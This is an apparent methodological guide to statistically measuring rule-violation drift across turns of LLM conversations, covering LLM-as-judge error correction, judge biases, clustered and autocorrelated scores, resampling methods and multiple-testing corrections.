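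Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the variance of each method. Applied to turn 40, with the same 200 human labels, their formulas give these standard errors:

| Method | 100 judged replies | Unlimited judged replies |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 2.1 points | 2.1 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 6.2 points | 3.1 points |
| PPI | 4.4 points | 2.3 points |
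| PPI++ | 2.0 points | 1.8 points |

With a judge this poor, using the 200 human labels alone would be better than applying the Rogan–Gladen correction. The judge does help at turn 1, where its specificity is 0.98 and unlimited judging would reduce the Rogan–Gladen standard error to 1.7 points. Lee and colleagues similarly found that whether a judge helps depends on the task. None of seven judges was accurate enough to improve on human labels alone for the chatbot votes, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

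Chen and colleagues simulated 2,000 items with 20, 100 or 200 human labels. When sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++. They also used real votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, labelling a random tenth of each set, or roughly 40 to 50 comparisons. The 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with PPI and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen. In several cases, intervals from the judge's raw marks never contained the true value.

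These results assume that the labelled items are a random sample of the items being measured. Lee and colleagues kept the true accuracy at 50% but varied the calibration set's accuracy from 25% to 75%. PPI became biased because it corrects for the judge's average error, which depends on the proportion of violations. Rogan–Gladen did not become biased because it uses the judge's sensitivity and specificity, which need not change with that proportion.

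This matters for drift because the violation rate may change between early and late turns. Suppose the true rate rises from 10% to 20%, the judge's error rates stay constant, and all the labels come from early turns. PPI adds the same 0.2-point correction to early and late turns, so it estimates a late rate of 17.8%. Rogan–Gladen correctly gives 20%. If the judge's specificity changes, neither method works without late labels. With random samples from both early and late turns, PPI++ is the better choice. Rogan–Gladen is useful when the calibration set includes extra violations by design.

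### When the judge remembers its earlier verdicts

To save money, an evaluator may judge a whole chat in a single conversation with the judge, asking for a verdict on each reply in turn. The judge's earlier verdicts then stay in its context and can change the later ones.

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) measured this effect with 12 models and 84,088 calls. The models gave yes-or-no verdicts on code, online comments and meals. Each item appeared either alone or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier verdicts, which were 90% "yes", 90% "no" or evenly split. The overall effect was d = −0.17, an average shift of 0.17 standard deviations, or about 5 percentage points. A model's most common answer changed in 15% of comparisons. The effect was larger for items on which a model was initially most uncertain (d = −0.36) than for those on which it always gave the same answer (d = −0.15).

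The shift was the same after 5 earlier verdicts as after 50. Temkit did not test fewer than five. A follow-up with Llama 3.2 3B found a larger shift at 50, so the plateau may not hold for every model. But a judge that scores a chat's turns in order has no earlier verdicts at turn 1 and five at turn 6, so it may show most of the shift by then. The scores would then jump early and stay level, as they do in some cases of real drift.

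The direction of the shift is uncertain. Temkit interprets the minus sign as a move towards "no", but the paper defines its score so that a negative value after mostly "no" verdicts means fewer "no" answers. In the follow-up on code review, the probability of "yes" also rose after both kinds of one-sided history. An evaluator should therefore avoid the effect rather than try to subtract it. About 7% of the answers were unusable, and under the least favourable assumption about them the effect nearly disappears (d = −0.03).

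Temkit recommends a fresh context for each item or, if that costs too much, mixing items with expected "yes" and "no" answers. Mixing alone does not restore the original verdicts, since histories split evenly between "yes" and "no" also shifted them. Shuffling replies from all turns helps a drift study more, because early and late replies then follow the same mix of verdicts on average.

Using a fresh context can hide drift if the judge receives only the reply. A customer might ask, "So you'll send the money back if it doesn't fit?" and the assistant might answer, "Yes, of course." That answer breaks the refund rule, but nobody could tell from the answer alone. Such replies may well become more common as a chat goes on. Suppose they make up half of the violations at turn 40 and the judge misses them all, so its sensitivity falls from 0.80 to 0.40 while its specificity stays at 0.98. If the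 true rate doubles from 10% to 20%, the observed rate falls slightly, from 9.8% to 9.6%.

The evaluator can start a new judge conversation for every reply and include the chat transcript. This removes the judge's earlier verdicts but keeps the evidence. However, a full transcript is much longer at turn 40 than at turn 1, which may change the judge's accuracy. If the judge sees only the last three turns, the length stays similar, but the judge misses violations that depend on earlier turns. I'd use the short window for the judge and give human labellers the full history, so that the calibration measures what the judge misses because of the window.

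Another check is to insert known violations at chosen turns and count how many the judge catches. *RankJudge* (2026) tests judges this way, adding controlled errors to multi-turn conversations. Inserted violations may be easier to spot than natural ones, but they are useful when natural ones are rare.

### When judges disagree

Ding and colleagues tested how much their drift measurements depended on the judge by having five models from different families score replies from all 57 coding sessions. The average drift gap, on a 0-to-3 scale, ranged from −0.12 with a GPT judge to +0.17 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the study's main judge. The five-judge average was +0.04, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.06. When they combined only the Claude and GPT judges, the interval included zero.

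A difference in strictness cannot explain the change of sign, because it would affect the scores after filler and after a real session equally. At least some of the judges must have treated the two kinds of replies differently, or interpreted the scoring guide differently. They saw only the probe and the reply, so hiding the position and the type of history was not enough to make them agree. However, every judge found more drift in Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 than in Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

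Small samples can make judges seem to disagree more than they do. In an earlier check with five replies per arm, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave Haiku 4.5 a gap of +0.80 and GPT-5 gave it −0.20. With 125 replies per arm, the gaps were +0.90 and +0.82. Ding and colleagues attribute the earlier disagreement to chance and to GPT-5 verdicts that were cut off.

Averaging several judges helps less than one might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculates how many independent judges a panel of k judges is worth:

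effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation between their errors)

Nine judges from seven model families had an average error correlation of 0.39 when deciding whether one sentence followed from another, which made their votes equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. The last four judges added only 0.22 to that total. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. A simulated panel with similar error rates but independent mistakes was right about 94% of the time, and better ways of combining the real judges' votes closed at most 11% of that gap. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, so even a unanimous verdict can be wrong.

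*SynthAVE* (2026), which labels product data, used 21 judge configurations that together gave about as much information as 2.6 independent votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a judge from another family helps more than giving the same judge a new prompt. Asking one model repeatedly helps least. Yang and colleagues found error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated votes from the same Qwen3 judge. The smallest Qwen3 judge was 46.3% accurate with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

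In a drift study, the errors that judges share matter most. If all five judges give more false alarms on long replies, their average will too. Five judges can reveal disagreement, but 200 human labels from late turns are better evidence of whether the scores are right.

### When the judge itself changes

A silent update can affect the judge as well as the model under test. If an evaluator scores all the turn-1 replies first and the turn-40 replies last, an update in between can create false drift. If that update lowered the judge's specificity from 0.98 to 0.90, it would reproduce the earlier example exactly.

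*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) detects such changes with an anchor set, a fixed collection of replies with human labels. The current judge repeatedly rescores the anchors during the study. Since the replies and labels never change, a systematic change in the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels must come from the judge. The method detected a switch from one Gemini version to another in all 60 runs, and never attributed the change to the system under test. When Li gave the judge a stricter prompt, the method identified the cause correctly in 110 of 120 runs.

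Checking scores repeatedly requires a test designed for it. One common procedure, which applied an ordinary significance test after every new score, raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs where nothing had changed. Li used a sequential test, which limits the total chance of a false alarm however often the evaluator checks.

A newer or larger judge is not necessarily more accurate. On one set of human preferences, Yang and colleagues measured 77.9% accuracy for the smallest Qwen3 judge and 76.9% for one with nearly 20 times as many parameters. The evaluator should therefore calibrate any replacement judge separately and rescore all the replies with it.

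### A procedure for the support chats

1. Fix the judge's exact version, prompt and settings before scoring. Save its raw answers, because cut-off or unreadable answers can otherwise pass for verdicts.

2. Remove turn numbers and timestamps. Start a fresh judge context for each reply, with the same number of preceding turns wherever possible.

3. Shuffle all 4,000 replies before scoring them, so that a change in the judge affects early and late turns alike. Score an anchor set at the start, middle and end of the job to detect such a change.

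4. Draw 200 replies at random from each of turns 1–5, 18–22 and 36–40 for people to label. The middle sample is there because the judge's error may not change in a straight line. Include replies that the judge passed, since labelling only flagged replies would leave its sensitivity unknown. Give the labellers the full history but not the judge's verdicts, and have two people label some of the same replies. In Temkit's study, five people sorting items into clear and ambiguous cases agreed only moderately.

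5. Estimate sensitivity and specificity separately for each group of turns. With about 180 acceptable replies per group, a fall in specificity from 0.98 to 0.90 would be more than three standard errors. Twenty violations leave a sensitivity of 0.80 uncertain by about 18 points either way, so insert extra violations if its value matters. Small errors in specificity matter more in a study of first failures, because false alarms accumulate over 40 turns.

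6. Correct each group with its own labels and include the calibration uncertainty in the interval. Report the raw rates and the human-only rates next to the corrected ones. For a true rise from 10% to 20%, 200 human labels at each end give a standard error of about 3.5 points, before any allowance for replies that come from the same chat.

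## Accounting for dependence between turns

If the 4,000 support marks were independent, the standard error of their 15% overall violation rate would be √(0.1275/4,000), or 0.56 percentage points. Because marks from the same chat are correlated, the true standard error is about 1.7 points. An evaluator who compared two assistants using the smaller figure would often declare them different when they behave the same.

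### Three sources of dependence

Scores can persist from one turn to the next. If the assistant promises a refund at turn 12, it may repeat the promise at turn 13, but the influence usually fades over later turns. Lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between scores on consecutive turns, measures this persistence. In the simplest model, called AR(1), the correlation between scores k turns apart is the lag-1 value raised to the power k. If the lag-1 value is 0.5, scores five turns apart have a correlation of about 0.03.

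Turns can also be dependent because some conversations have a higher chance of violations throughout. A pushy customer, for example, may raise that chance for a whole chat, so marks 30 turns apart are as correlated as neighbouring ones. The ICC of 0.2 in the running example describes this kind of dependence.

A shared level reduces the information in the marks far more than persistence does, even when neighbouring marks have the same correlation. If a correlation of 0.2 faded as in the AR(1) model, the 4,000 marks would carry as much information about the overall rate as 2,700 independent marks. With a shared level, they carry only as much as 455 independent marks. Evaluators can miss a shared level if they calculate autocorrelation separately within each chat, because that calculation compares each mark with the chat's own average. In the support chats, this autocorrelation would be close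 to zero.

Conversations can resemble each other too, if they share a user, a script or a scenario. *Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* (2026) uses ten language versions of each source conversation, and these give an evaluator less information than ten unrelated conversations would. *Beyond Detection* (2026), which tests how well models defend against AI-generated social engineering, builds its conversations from 20 families of scenarios.

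### The design effect

Suppose a chat has m marks, each with variance v, and the correlation between any two of them equals the ICC. The variance of their sum is m × v for the marks themselves, plus m × (m − 1) × ICC × v for the pairs. Dividing by m² gives the variance of the chat's average:

variance of the average = (v/m) × [1 + (m − 1) × ICC]

Independent marks would have a variance of v/m. The factor in brackets is the design effect, and it stays the same when the evaluator averages over many independent chats of equal length. Dividing the number of marks by it gives the effective sample size:

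design effect = 1 + 39 × 0.2 = 8.8

effective sample size = 4,000/8.8 ≈ 455

Making the 100 conversations longer would add little, because with an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.2 the effective sample size cannot exceed 100/0.2 = 500, however long they run. A small ICC can also matter when conversations are long. An ICC of 0.02 gives a design effect of 1.8 with 40 turns per conversation and 11 with 500.

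When conversation lengths vary, *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* suggests using the average length if the variation is small, or the maximum to be conservative. Suppose half the support chats had 10 turns and half had 70. The average length of 40 would again give a design effect of 8.8, and the maximum would give 14.8. The exact value is 13.3, which is closer to the maximum because most of the replies come from the long chats.

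Shared scripts increase the design effect further. Suppose the shop produced its 100 chats by running 20 customer scripts five times each, and marks from different chats with the same script have a correlation of 0.1. Each mark then has 39 relatives in its own chat and 160 in the other four:

design effect = 1 + 39 × 0.2 + 160 × 0.1 = 24.8

The 4,000 marks are now worth about 161 independent ones.

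### Why a change within conversations can be more precise

The design effect of 8.8 applies to the overall rate, and using it for drift would be a mistake. A chat's shared level affects its early and late marks equally, so it cancels out when the evaluator subtracts one from the other.

In the running example, the violation rate is on average 5.1 points higher in turns 21–40 than in turns 1–20. The standard error of this difference depends on where the marks come from and how the evaluator analyses them:

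| Early and late marks | Standard error |
|---|---|
| From the same 100 chats, analysed as differences within chats | 1.0 points |
| From the same 100 chats, wrongly treated as independent | 1.1 points |
| From 100 chats for the early turns and 100 others for the late turns | 2.5 points |

All three rows use 4,000 marks. Treating the marks as independent makes the result look slightly less precise than it is, by a factor of 1/√(1 − ICC). *Accounting for centre-effects in multicentre trials with a binary outcome* gives the same factor for medical trials that ignore which hospital a patient attended. Vierron and Giraudeau (2009) show in *Design effect in multicenter studies* that clustering can raise or lower a study's power, depending partly on how the two groups are spread across the centres.

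The gain shrinks if some chats drift more than others. If the true difference between early and late turns varied from chat to chat with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error would rise from 1.0 to 1.4 points. Treating the marks as independent would then overstate the precision. Similarly, for regression, MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, advise against relying only on a separate baseline for each cluster, because this removes the dependence only if the cluster's common influence affects all its observations equally.

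### One summary per conversation

The simplest safe method is to reduce each conversation to one number before testing. For each support chat, the evaluator subtracts the violation rate in turns 1–20 from the rate in turns 21–40. This leaves 100 differences, which are independent if the chats are. They average about 5.1 points, with a standard deviation of about 10. Dividing the standard deviation by √100 gives a standard error of about 1.0, so the 95% interval runs from about 3 to 7 points.

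*Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (2026), a study of persona drift, averages the turn scores within each dialogue and calculates the standard error across dialogues. An evaluator can also summarise each dialogue with a slope. Vossoughi, Ayatollahi and colleagues (2012) give guidelines for testing with each subject's average or fitted slope in *On summary measure analysis of linear trend repeated measures data*. In the support chats, averaging 100 fitted slopes would estimate the rise from turn 1 to turn 40 with a standard error of 1.7 points, compared with 4.5 when using only those two turns.

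This method gives every conversation equal weight, which can change the estimand. Suppose 50 chats of 10 turns have a violation rate of 10% and 50 chats of 70 turns have a rate of 20%. The average rate per chat is 15%, but 18.75% of all replies are violations. An operator who cares about the typical customer needs the per-chat average, while one who has to correct every false promise needs the rate across all replies. Slopes from very short chats are also noisy, yet they count as much as slopes from long ones.

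### Cluster-robust standard errors

Cluster-robust standard errors keep all the turns in the analysis and correct only the uncertainty. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends them for test questions that come in related groups. For an average, the calculation is:

standard error = √[sum over chats of (total deviation in the chat)²] / number of marks

The evaluator subtracts the overall rate of 0.15 from every mark and adds up the results within each chat. A chat with 14 violations has a total deviation of 14 − 6 = 8, and a chat with one violation has −5. If the marks were independent, the deviations within a chat would largely cancel and the typical total would be 2.3, but in the running example it is 6.7. The evaluator then squares the 100 totals, adds them, takes the square root and divides by 4,000. This gives a standard error of 1.7 points, the same as the design effect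 method.

The method requires chats to be independent of each other but allows any pattern of dependence within a chat, so the evaluator doesn't have to know the ICC or assume that all pairs of turns are equally similar. It also works for regression, where the evaluator multiplies each deviation from the fitted line by the predictor before adding the products within each chat. Mixed-effects models, covered later, instead describe the dependence explicitly.

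When Miller applied the correction to Anthropic models' results, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, but only from 0.46 to 0.51 on RACE-H, another reading test.

### The cluster bootstrap

The cluster bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling whole conversations. For the support chats, the steps are:

1. Draw 100 chats at random from the 100, putting each one back before the next draw. About 37 of the originals will be missing from a typical sample, and others will appear more than once.

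2. Keep all 40 turns of each drawn chat in order. Give repeated copies separate labels, so that the software does not merge them into one long chat.

3. Recalculate the quantity of interest, such as the difference between early and late turns.

4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as the 95% interval.

Resampling single turns would mix scores from different conversations and remove the dependence that the confidence interval has to reflect. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, shows the effect on 1,200 comparisons in 200 groups of six. Resampling whole groups instead of single comparisons widened the intervals by 11% to 27%, but the ranking of the models stayed the same in all 10,000 samples.

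Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for a simple average. It is more useful for quantities without a convenient formula, such as a violation rate corrected for the judge's errors. In each bootstrap round, the evaluator can recalculate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from the labelled replies in the resampled chats, so the interval includes uncertainty from both the sampling of chats and the estimates of the judge's error rates.

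*ClusterBootstrap*, which introduces a software package for the method, advises that the resampling should imitate how the data were generated. If the shop ran 20 scripts five times each, the evaluator should draw scripts and keep all five chats from each. If a real-history arm and a filler arm share those scripts, each draw should include the matching chats from both arms. *Beyond Detection* resamples its scenario families this way, and cautions that the intervals reflect variation among scenarios its researchers constructed and are not guarantees about deployment.

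Clustering at too fine a level, such as by chat when chats share scripts, produces false positives. According to MacKinnon and colleagues, the problem gets worse if the number of observations grows while the number of clusters stays the same. Clustering at too coarse a level loses power, and with few clusters it can also produce false positives. One of their rules of thumb is to use the level that gives the largest standard error. They also say never to cluster at a finer level than the one at which a treatment was assigned, so if the shop assigns whole chats to a control arm, clustering by turn is too fine.

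### What to do with few or unequal clusters

No fixed number of conversations is enough in every study. MacKinnon and colleagues report that the most common cluster-robust standard errors can be fairly reliable with 20 similar clusters and unreliable with 200 or more very unequal ones. In one simulation they describe, a single cluster held half the data, and the false-positive rate of a nominal 5% test approached 50% as the number of clusters rose to 201.

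Evaluators should at least replace the usual multiplier of 1.96 with a value from the t distribution, using the number of clusters minus one as the degrees of freedom. The multiplier is 1.98 for 100 clusters, 2.26 for 10 and 3.18 for four. This helps when there are few clusters but does little to correct for clusters of unequal size.

A jackknife is more robust to unequal sizes. The evaluator leaves out one chat at a time and recalculates the estimate. With G chats, the variance is:

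variance = [(G − 1)/G] × sum of (estimate without one chat − full estimate)²

The calculation also shows which chats have an unusual influence on the result. *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023) tested such methods on artificial data with 50 clusters and found them remarkably robust. The clusters were as unequal in size as the numbers of companies incorporated in different US states.

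For linear regression, MacKinnon and colleagues recommend the wild cluster bootstrap in almost all cases. The evaluator fits the model with the effect set to zero, then creates new datasets by randomly either keeping the signs of all the residuals in a chat or reversing them all. Every dataset has the same chats with the same lengths, whereas ordinary resampling may include a very long chat three times or leave it out. With 16 chats there are 65,536 possible sign patterns, but with four there are only 16, too few for a useful 5% test.

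Small samples are even harder to analyse when violations are rare. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) analysed 20 test items, with 84 replies to each, using a regression for yes-or-no outcomes. For one effect on harmful compliance, the standard calculation gave p = 0.025 and the cluster bootstrap gave p = 0.18. The estimate kept its sign in 99.5% of the resamples, but some resamples contained so few harmful replies that their standard errors became unstable. The paper treats 0.025 as its main result, which seems too confident because the standard calculation also relies on having many clusters. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against such large-sample approximations below a few hundred data points and offers a Bayesian model of clustered scores instead.

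An evaluator can check a method on the actual data with a placebo test. Here, the evaluator would split the 100 support chats at random into two groups of 50, test for a difference in the overall violation rate, and repeat this 1,000 times. A sound test at the 5% level should give a significant result in about 50 of the splits, while one that treats all 4,000 marks as independent would do so in about 500.

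### Correlating two persistent series

Evaluators may also want to know what accompanies violations, such as whether the assistant breaks its rule more often in long replies. This involves correlating two series across the turns of a conversation, and the persistence of both series affects how the correlation should be interpreted.

Suppose the series are unrelated, follow the AR(1) model and have lag-1 autocorrelations a and b. The estimated correlation depends on the products of the two scores at each turn, and products k turns apart have a correlation of (ab)ᵏ. Adding these up over all distances multiplies the variance of the estimated correlation by:

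1 + 2 × [ab + (ab)² + (ab)³ + …] = (1 + ab)/(1 − ab)

The effective sample size is therefore:

effective sample size = n × (1 − ab)/(1 + ab)

Bartlett published this result in 1935. *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation* also gives a more general version, which sums the products of the two series' autocorrelations at every distance and does not assume the AR(1) model.

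Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, works through an example with 200 turns. A metric with a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.8 has a correlation of 0.15 with a label whose autocorrelation is 0.33. The ordinary test gives t = 2.13 and p = 0.034. Since ab = 0.264, the effective sample size is:

200 × 0.736/1.264 ≈ 116.5

With this number, t falls to 1.62 and p rises to 0.11. The correlation is still 0.15, but it is no longer statistically significant.

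If the label had no autocorrelation, the effective sample size would be the full 200 turns, however persistent the metric was. If the label's autocorrelation were close to 1, it would be only about 22. Drift studies are often close to the second case because one of the two series is the turn number, which rises steadily throughout the conversation. A persistent score then has an effective sample size much smaller than its number of turns.

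### Schessl's test on real conversations

Schessl then measured how often such corrections change conclusions. The data were 202 conversations, totalling 11,639 turns, between four German-speaking users and ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini or Claude. A language-model judge gave each turn three yes-or-no labels, including one for manipulative behaviour by the assistant. Schessl calculated 66 metrics, such as how far each reply moved from the previous one in embedding space, and tested 113 metric-label pairs.

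Average lag-1 autocorrelation ranged from −0.39 to 0.92 across the metrics. Running totals had the highest autocorrelation because each value includes all the earlier ones. Differences between successive values often had the lowest.

When Schessl pooled all turns as if they were independent, 65 associations were significant after a standard correction for multiple testing. Only 35 remained significant (a 46.2% drop) under both a test based on the two-series formula and a cluster bootstrap. All 65 passed the formula test, so the 30 that dropped out all failed the bootstrap. This is probably because the formula accounts only for persistence, while the bootstrap also reflects differences between conversations. About 40% of the variation in the manipulation label was between conversations. One running total had a correlation of 0.186 with that label over 11,395 turns, but the bootstrap gave p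 = 0.059, and the correlation within conversations was only 0.024.

In simulations with no real associations, pooled tests had a false-positive rate between 0.047 and 0.057 when either series lacked autocorrelation, but the rate reached 0.706 when both were highly persistent. Correcting with the formula alone still gave rates of up to 0.520, partly because autocorrelation estimates from short conversations are too low. For a metric with a true autocorrelation of 0.9, the average estimate was 0.745. The cluster bootstrap's false-positive rate never exceeded 0.063.

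The loss was much smaller in three public collections of conversations between people, at 0% for DailyDialog and MELD and 5.3% for Switchboard, where one of 19 associations disappeared. These collections have at least a thousand conversations each, and their labels had average autocorrelations near or below zero. In a fourth collection, of counselling sessions, Schessl changed only the resampling unit, from single utterances to whole recordings. The intervals widened by a median factor of 1.7, and the widest grew fourfold.

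The 46.2% figure is therefore specific to one dataset. One user supplied 79.1% of the turns, and when that user was excluded, 27 of 40 associations (67.5%) disappeared under a slightly different criterion. Handling missing values at the start of conversations differently lowered the main figure to 36.1%. The judge also received its own labels for the previous five turns at the start of each new batch, which may have made the labels more persistent.

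An association that fails the stricter test may still be real, because the test also misses real effects. In the simulations, it detected a true correlation of 0.05 only 28% of the time when both series were highly persistent. Still, associations that passed it replicated more often in a separate analysis of 36 held-out conversations, where 10 of 35 replicated, compared with 2 of 21 that had passed only the pooled test.

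### Resampling does not remove the effect of turn position

One association that passed every test in Schessl's main analysis was probably an artefact. The metric measured changes in a quantity calculated over a moving window of recent turns. During the first 20 turns, while the window was filling, nearly every change was positive. The manipulation label was also rarer in those turns (15.5%, compared with 29.6% later). Together these patterns produced a correlation of −0.127. Once the window had filled, the correlation was 0.008.

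The cluster bootstrap couldn't detect this because, whichever conversations the evaluator draws, the window fills over the same opening turns, and the label is rarer in those turns.

The same can happen in the support chats. Suppose each reply is ten words longer than the previous one, and length has no effect on violations. Length and violations still have a correlation of about 0.08, because both increase with turn number. Resampling chats gives an interval from roughly 0.055 to 0.11, which excludes zero. Collecting more chats would narrow the interval around the same misleading value.

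Shuffling one series or shifting it in time does not solve the problem either. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested both methods on series that shared a trend. In one set of 2,000 runs, both methods produced a significant link in every run. Shuffling within short blocks of time, where the trend is nearly flat, avoided the error. For the support chats, the evaluator can pair the reply lengths from one chat with the violation marks from another, turn for turn. These mismatched pairs would also have a correlation of about 0.08, which would show that turn position alone can explain the correlation within chats.

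An evaluator measuring drift cannot adjust for turn number, because that would remove the change they want to measure. Without that adjustment, anything else that changes with turn number, such as the share of customers who demand a refund, can be mistaken for drift. Bootstrapping does not fix this, because every bootstrap sample will contain the same change. Instead, the evaluator can generate a control reply to each late message in a fresh context, take the difference between the two replies' scores, and resample those differences by chat.

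## Testing each turn and correcting for many tests

The most direct way to look for drift is to test each turn separately. For the support chats, the evaluator subtracts each chat's mark at turn 1 from its mark at turn 2 and tests whether the 100 differences average zero. Repeating this for each later turn through turn 40 gives 39 tests in total. With a control arm, the evaluator instead subtracts the mark of a matched control reply at each turn. This gives 40 tests, including a null test at turn 1, where neither arm has any history.

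Dependence between turns does not invalidate any single test. Each chat contributes one difference to the test at turn 12, so the 100 differences are independent if the chats are. But tests at different turns are correlated because they use the same chats.

Yes-or-no marks also give each test little usable data. If 10 of 100 chats break the rule at turn 1 and 20 do at turn 40, about four chats will appear in both counts. Sixteen chats will have got worse, six will have improved, and the other 78 differences will be zero. An exact test calculates how often a fair coin would split the 22 changed chats at least as unevenly as 16 to 6. It gives p = 0.052, compared with 0.026 from the normal approximation. *KnowMT-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of long factual answers, had a similar problem when it used rank tests to compare 13 models' single-turn and multi-turn results. On one measure, 11 models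 changed in the expected direction or stayed the same, but only three changes were significant. The paper notes that ties reduce the power of such tests.

### How false positives accumulate

If an assistant does not drift, each test at the 5% level has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. For 40 independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is:

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ = 87%

Comparing every turn with turn 1 lowers the chance of at least one false positive from 86%, the figure for 39 independent tests, to about 57%. All 39 tests share the turn-1 marks, which contribute half of the random variation in each difference, so any two tests have a correlation of 0.5. The average number of false positives is still about two, so when false positives occur, they tend to occur several at a time.

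Suppose the violation rate is 10% throughout, but turn 1 happens to have only four violations. Every later turn then looks worse by comparison, and on average about seven of them will be significantly worse. A plot would show an early jump that lasts for the rest of the conversation, as some real drift does. Comparing each turn with its own separate set of control replies avoids this problem, but using the same set for all turns does not.

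### Bonferroni, Holm and the false discovery rate

The familywise error rate is the chance of at least one false positive in a set of tests. The Bonferroni correction keeps it below 5% by dividing the 0.05 significance threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/39 = 0.0013 for the support chats. This works however the tests depend on each other, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances.

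Holm's method gives the same guarantee as the Bonferroni correction and flags at least as many turns. The evaluator sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/39, the next with 0.05/38, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the significant results. To control it at 5%, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure compares the k-th smallest of m p-values with a cut-off of 0.05 × k/m. It finds the largest k whose p-value is at or below its cut-off and declares the k smallest p-values significant, even if some of them are above their own cut-offs.

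Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency*, proved that this procedure also controls the false discovery rate for certain positively dependent tests. For any other dependence, they divide the cut-offs by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. With 39 tests that sum is 4.25, so their procedure is stricter than Bonferroni for the four smallest p-values and more lenient from the fifth onward.

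Their paper includes an experiment that compares six groups of mice with one control group, much as a drift study compares later turns with turn 1. The p-values were 0.002, 0.003, 0.012, 0.028, 0.101 and 0.183. Applying each procedure at the 5% level gives these results:

| Procedure | Cut-off for the k-th smallest of m p-values | Controls | Dependence it tolerates | Groups found different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
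| Bonferroni | 0.05/m | Familywise error rate | Any | 2 |
| Holm | 0.05/(m − k + 1) | Familywise error rate | Any | 3 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 0.05 × k/m | False discovery rate | None, or certain positive kinds | 4 |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli | 0.05 × k/[m × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m)] | False discovery rate | Any | 2 |

None of these procedures can fix p-values that are wrong to begin with. For example, many of Schessl's associations remained significant after a correction for multiple testing but not under the cluster bootstrap.

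The support chats show how much the corrections reduce the power to detect drift. Suppose every turn has exactly its expected number of violations. Comparing turn 40 with turn 1 gives a z (the difference divided by its standard error) of about 2.2 and a p-value of about 0.026. Without correction, turns 35 to 40 all differ significantly from turn 1. With Holm's method, none do, because the smallest of the 39 p-values is 0.026, which is 20 times the first cut-off of 0.0013. Benjamini–Hochberg also finds nothing, since the sixth-smallest p-value is 0.049 and would have to be below 0.008. Turn 40 would need 26 violations, against 10 at turn 1, to pass Holm's first cut-off.

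### Does Benjamini–Hochberg hold for correlated turns?

Benjamini and Yekutieli's proof covers one-sided comparisons with a shared control, such as testing whether each later turn is worse than turn 1. They left open whether the result also holds for two-sided tests, which look for a change in either direction. Many statisticians came to believe that it does when the test statistics are normally distributed, however they are correlated.

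Dobriban (2026), in *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR*, disproved this with a counterexample that GPT-5.6 Pro found in about 90 minutes. At a nominal level of 1%, the false discovery rate exceeded 1.04%. In the counterexample, a shared random influence shifts the results for a large group of true null hypotheses in one direction and the results for real effects in the other.

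The excess can be larger than that. Lei (2026), in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?*, constructed two-sided tests with a false discovery rate of about 6.3% at a nominal 5%, and one-sided tests with a rate of 8.1%. The one-sided construction needs negative correlations between true nulls and real effects. Nobody has proved that these are the worst cases. Still, an error rate of 6% instead of 5% would rarely change a conclusion about drift. An evaluator who only wants to know whether behaviour gets worse can use one-sided tests.

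Variation between studies is a more practical concern, because the false discovery rate is an average over many repetitions. In *Why the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates correlated noise, and when it does not*, Sun (2026) simulated 10,000 tests at a nominal false discovery rate of 10%, with no real effect in 90% of the tests. When the typical correlation was 0.1, false positives made up 9% of the findings on average, the same as for independent tests, but the standard deviation of that share across data sets rose from 1.1 to 5.2 percentage points.

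The average share of false findings stays stable because noise that creates more false findings usually creates more findings altogether, which limits the change in the share. Sun's theory covers weak correlations, but the tests against turn 1 correlate at 0.5. An evaluator who finds ten significant turns therefore cannot assume that about 5% of them are false. All ten may be real, or an unusual turn 1 may have produced most of them.

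### The maximum-statistic permutation test

Bonferroni and Holm allow for the worst possible dependence. A permutation test can use the dependence actually present in the data. With a control arm, the steps are:

1. Subtract the control score from the real score at each turn, so that each chat has a series of 40 differences.

2. Toss a coin for each chat. On tails, reverse the sign of its whole series, which amounts to swapping the real and control replies.

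3. Calculate the test statistic at every turn and keep only the largest, ignoring its sign.

4. Repeat this several thousand times. The 95th percentile of the largest values is the cut-off for every turn in the original data.

If the history has no effect, the real and control replies are interchangeable, and the swapped data are as likely as the original. *Dynamics of scene representations in the human brain* makes the equivalent swap by reversing the sign of each participant's whole series of brain measurements. Swapping single turns separately would destroy the dependence between turns, just as resampling single turns does in a bootstrap.

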